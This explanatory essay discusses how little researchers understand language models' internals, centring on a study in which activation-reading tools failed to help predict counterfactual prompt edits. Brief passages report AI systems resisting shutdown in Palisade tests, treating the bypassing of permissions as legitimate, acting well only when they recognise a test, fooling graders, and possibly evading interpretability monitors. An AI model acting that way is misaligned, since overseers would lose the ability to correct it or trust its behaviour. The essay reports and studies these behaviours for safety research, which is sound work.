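The largest networks in the bracket experiment had 153,000 parameters. Google's language model Gemma-3-27B has 27 billion, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of networks, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers can see all of a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) but don't know what any of them mean.

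### What researchers say they understand

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or sometimes makes a mistake. He quotes Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than built.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Researchers soon found that most single neurons in language models respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. They can partly separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into "features", which are combinations of neurons that each match one recognisable concept, such as hedging or hesitating. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude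 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the 30 million about 3% of the total at most.

Researchers have also traced some circuits, in which features act on each other. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions.

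Nanda once hoped that researchers would completely reverse-engineer models. By 2025 he thought models were too complex and messy for anyone to guarantee, for example, that a model isn't deceptive. He expected researchers to understand models partially, and thought this would be useful alongside other safeguards.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are no more confident in a more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they write that many behaviours remain unexplained. One method of explaining them is to build a simpler stand-in for the model that people can read more easily. Training one kind of stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider such training intractable for the leading models. The stand-in may also produce the same outputs as the model by a different method, much as heapsort and quicksort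 sort a list in different ways, so a mechanism that researchers find in the stand-in may not exist in the model.

Even careful explanations of small networks have needed correcting. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues explained how some of these networks learn group operations. A year later, Stander and others argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. A third group then found both explanations incomplete. Nanda told Wiblin that he thinks he believes the third paper but isn't entirely sure.

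A mistaken explanation can last for a while because many predictions based on it are correct. Nanda's example is an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave directions to the tower in Rome, which suggested that the researchers had replaced the old fact with a new one. Later work showed that they had in effect added a much stronger record of the new fact on top of the old one. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model answered "Rome". Someone who believed that the researchers had cleanly replaced one fact would not have predicted this answer.

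### Explaining odd answers by editing the prompt

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so they can't check an explanation directly. They can check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different, a test called counterfactual simulatability. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to run this test on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted or chosen in advance.

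Their system, CHIVE, consists mostly of AI models. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for something unexpected that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. It then tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses for each. Another model answers the question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

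One of these behaviours came up when a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained this JavaScript function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, even though it followed each step of the arithmetic correctly. After the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

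| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed, to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Both names changed, to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Both names changed, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Only `max` changed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` changed, to `offset` | 7% |
| A comment added to explain what each number does | 73% |
| The function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

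The error apparently depends on the names `min` and `max` occurring together. If `max` alone caused it by suggesting an upper limit, the error should have persisted when only `min` was changed, but it nearly disappeared. Programmers made comparable mistakes with the C patterns that Gopstein and colleagues tested.

Karvonen and colleagues took up to four claims from each investigation that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the edit moved it by at most 15. They left out claims in between because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of the rate. If a behaviour really occurs half the time, two batches of 30 will typically differ by about 13 points through chance alone, so chance might explain a shift of 20 points. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator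 had thought each of those edits promising enough to try.

The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether looking inside Gemma would help someone judge these claims. The "someone" was Claude Opus 4.8. It received the original conversation and one claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it had only this transcript. In others it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

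- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder produces a written description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder, in this set-up, lists the 15 most active features at each chosen place in the text, with a short label for each.

The tools were read-only because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations would have been running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

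The scores below use the same measure as the forecasts about bracket networks. Here, it is the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
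| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

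The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, and found the cause explicitly stated for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every position in the conversation, not just those the predictor had asked about, raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the transcript. The people who learned the invented physics of the *Star Trek* panel similarly had plenty of information about what was inside but little about what led to what.

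The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, it became more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The tool's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one. But the name was also in the prompt, as a default value for an unrelated function, and Gemma had copied it from there. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor gave this outcome a 56% chance from the transcript alone and a 32% chance after using the tool.

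### Planted behaviours and untestable ones

The same kinds of tool had done well in "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and auditors try to discover it. Nanda mentions a contest that Samuel Marks ran at Anthropic, which the teams with sparse autoencoders won. Another game used a model that had learned to keep a word secret. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor could find the word by looking for a concept that was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the conversation. That method doesn't help with `randomNum`, because the cause is visible but hard to pick out from dozens of other things that might have been the cause.

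Marks also co-wrote the new study. In a comment on the researchers' post about it, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he called it a fair test on which the tools might well have helped, and said the result lowered his opinion of them. But he thinks the result doesn't weaken the strongest argument for them. Anyone with access to Gemma can answer every question in the test by editing the prompt, and he expects tools that read activations to matter most for questions that can't be answered that way.

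His main example is a model that refrains from harming someone only because it has recognised that it is being tested. To check this by experiment, researchers would need a test that the model took for a real situation, and it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which an AI model could kill someone. He also mentions answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, where the model's activations might still show that it represents the answer as flawed.

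Marks is probably right about where the tools are most needed, but that doesn't show that they work there. It's difficult to find out, because nobody can check the answers in these cases. If a tool adds nothing in cases where people can check the answers, they need some other reason to trust it elsewhere. The auditing games provide one, but only for models with planted quirks.

This matters because Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. One claim based on them was that a model viewed bypassing permissions as a legitimate strategy. As the post notes, this is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not held that view, which is a claim about what would happen in different circumstances. The researchers recommend treating causal claims that rest on these tools as only suggestive.

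The result also has limitations. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. More elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might leave clearer signs in the activations. All three tools read activations, but the missing connection may be easier to find in the weights. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

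### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a certain edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 50 times as many parameters. Both models improved substantially on claims they hadn't seen, and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score from reading the same transcripts.

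Some of this carried over to a different kind of question. The models judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, after the user had offered an opinion. They were then asked whether their verdict would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model had always answered no, and after training it still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference.

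To test whether the trained models had learned to draw on information about their own workings, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training therefore seems to have taught them patterns in a model's behaviour, which another model can learn just as well from the same records. The bracket networks were also easiest to predict from records of similar networks.

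Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Weak predictors improved when given the explanations, but strong ones got worse because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### From programmers to models

The reader who estimated that fewer than 5% of developers really understand quicksort added that the algorithm is trivially simple compared with a large model. The argument is that few engineers deeply understand even small algorithms, which people designed and can read in full. Large models are vastly bigger, and nobody designed the algorithms inside them, so people should expect to understand these models only shallowly.

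The 5% figure is weak evidence, but the errors in Bentley's classes, the textbooks and the Java library support the first premise without it. Most of those errors involved unusual inputs, so the premise is true only if understanding is defined strictly.

Gemma has 27 billion parameters, about 62 million times as many as the 432-weight AlgZoo network that researchers can't yet explain. But size is a poor measure of difficulty, as the Collatz rule and the wide random networks showed. The lack of a designer probably matters more, because someone reading a network's weights can't assume that a given weight has a particular purpose.

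The conclusion should also include what people can expect to be bad at. Amodei's account of "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, fits the comparison with programmers best. He writes that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that the only way to discover one is to stumble on it by experiment. A jailbreak is roughly like the sorted list that makes a simple quicksort slow, except that nobody can derive a jailbreak from the model's structure with school arithmetic.

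### Best efforts and shared efforts

It seems unfair to judge what people can understand by the typical programmer, just as it would be unfair to judge how well people understand jet engines by asking passengers. The relevant measure is how well the most knowledgeable people understand a system after a serious attempt, and McIlroy's work on quicksort sets a very high standard.

This is a good objection to the argument as it stands, but it doesn't make the conclusion more hopeful. The best efforts to understand networks have achieved much less than the best efforts to understand sorting, as AlgZoo and the three successive explanations of group operations show. Such efforts also take time. The organ-pipe problem went unnoticed for years, whereas an AI company may replace its leading model within months. If the argument is revised to meet the objection, though, it rests on research about networks,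 and the evidence about programmers adds little.

Perhaps no one person has to understand a whole model, because researchers could in principle divide up its features, as software teams divide up a program. If 1,000 people split the 30 million features that Anthropic found and spent ten minutes on each, they would finish in about two and a half working years. A billion features would take them about 83 working years. According to Nanda, the field has a couple of hundred people.

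The bigger problem is that training gives a model no interfaces. The same neuron takes part in many concepts, so there are no boundaries along which researchers could divide the work. Even someone who knew each of the 30 million features individually might know little about how they interact. Researchers trace circuits, such as the one from Dallas to Austin, to try to understand these interactions. If they could find millions of such circuits and show that each works independently, dividing the work would be much more realistic.

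### Machines as analysts

AI models can label features, so people don't have to label a billion of them by hand. Amodei describes this method, in which a model examines each feature and writes down what it seems to mean. CHIVE automates more of the work. It chose the behaviours, proposed possible causes, designed the edits and wrote the explanations, for about $1.90 per investigation in fees for the investigator model. Computers have also helped with ordinary algorithms, as in the proof about TimSort.

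The two cases differ in how people know that the machine is right. A simple program can check each step of a formal proof, but Karvonen and colleagues had no such check for CHIVE's explanations. They assumed that many were partly wrong and used only the measured effects of the edits. Those measurements are reliable whichever model suggests the edit, so automation works well for any question that an experiment can settle. For other questions, people would have to trust one model's explanation of another when they understand neither. The Twitch example shows that this can go wrong, since the tool misled Claude even though Claude was a capable analyst with accurate access to the transcript.

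Barez and colleagues also suggest that if developers use these methods to police models, a sufficiently capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the methods miss them. This is still a conjecture about future models. Programmers don't have this problem, because a sorting routine doesn't adapt to whoever is studying it.

Machines might also produce an explanation that only machines can use, a possibility the Alignment Research Center accepts. Such an explanation could be enough for people who want to know how often a model will fail, but it would be less useful to someone who has to decide whether a failure matters.

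### How much understanding a prediction needs

Every day, people predict how language models will behave without knowing anything about their weights. Claude Opus 4.8 could tell true claims about Gemma from false ones fairly well just by reading. Most purposes may not require full understanding.

Nanda's experience supports this. In a test by the organisation Palisade Research, models resisted being shut down, and some people took this as a sign of an instinct for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan at Google DeepMind investigated by reading the models' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and didn't need to look at their activations. The reasoning there was that a shutdown would prevent the models from finishing their remaining maths problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance fell to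 zero.

But a chain of thought can also point to the wrong cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning visible, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. Someone who relied on the stated reason would have expected no change.

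Simple measurements of activations can also be useful. Nanda's team found that linear probes, which detect a pattern of activations associated with one concept, identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when a jailbreak had got past the model's normal refusals. Probes need little enough computation to run on every request, but their usefulness depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misclassifies 0.1% of both harmful and harmless requests, it will raise about ten false alarms for each harmful request it catches. Barez and colleagues add that such methods often work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop them.

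So partial understanding helps a lot in predicting ordinary behaviour, as it did for the users of TimSort. It is much weaker evidence that something will never happen. In the interview, Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda agreed that interpretability can't rule it out, and added that no other method can either. He would combine several imperfect safeguards and hope that they don't all fail on the same input. For someone who accepts that approach, how often the safeguards fail together matters more than whether people understand the model, but such joint failures are also rare and hard to measure.

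### An AI program that people could read

Mayer would avoid the problem by writing the system as an explicit, readable program instead of training it. Another forum user was fairly sure this is impossible. Mayer replied by asking how neural networks and brains build a picture of the world if no set of instructions for doing so exists.

His reply shows that instructions exist, but not that people could read them. A trained network is already a set of instructions. A shorter, tidier program might do the same job. Or the job might require millions of loosely related facts and exceptions. An explicit program might then be about as long as the network and, as Byrnes argued about image classifiers, not much easier to read. Nobody has written a program that shows which of these is true.

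The evidence about programmers applies more directly to Mayer's proposal than to trained models, because his program would be code that people designed. It would have names, comments and interfaces, so engineers could divide it up, and they could prove things about parts of it. They would also make mistakes like those in binary search and TimSort, probably thousands of them. But de Gouw and colleagues could repair TimSort once they had found its error, and researchers can seldom repair a trained network that way.

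### The case for optimism

Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, like a brain scan. His main reason is the speed of recent progress. A year before he wrote, researchers could not yet identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its steps. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

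Researchers also have far better access to a network than biologists have to a brain. They can copy it, run it again on the same input, and change one thing at a time. In Nanda's example, a model can name the sports that Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth played. Researchers can ask it about Babe Ruth while replacing the activations in one part of the network with those from the question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably holds the relevant knowledge. Neuroscientists can't experiment this precisely, but in the 1950s, without anything close to a full account of how a brain works, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where a small current acted as a reward.

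The comparison gives some hope of finding useful ways to influence a system, but less hope of guaranteeing how it will behave. An experimenter who knows that a current works as a reward in most rats still knows little about what one rat will do in a new situation. Even complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it, as Jonas and Kording found with their microprocessor.

Another hope is to train networks that are easier to understand. Nobody trained today's models for this, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. Barez and colleagues discuss several attempts, including training that leaves most weights at zero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to follow. If this worked at a large scale without making models much less capable, a model's size would be less of an obstacle to understanding it, and its features might have boundaries somewhat like those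 between software components.

Amodei worries that none of this will come in time, because the models are improving faster than the methods for studying them. Karvonen and colleagues have made one part of the progress measurable by publishing their claims and the code that produced them. Anyone with a new tool can test whether it helps a predictor score above the 0.81 that Claude Opus 4.8 gets from reading the conversation.
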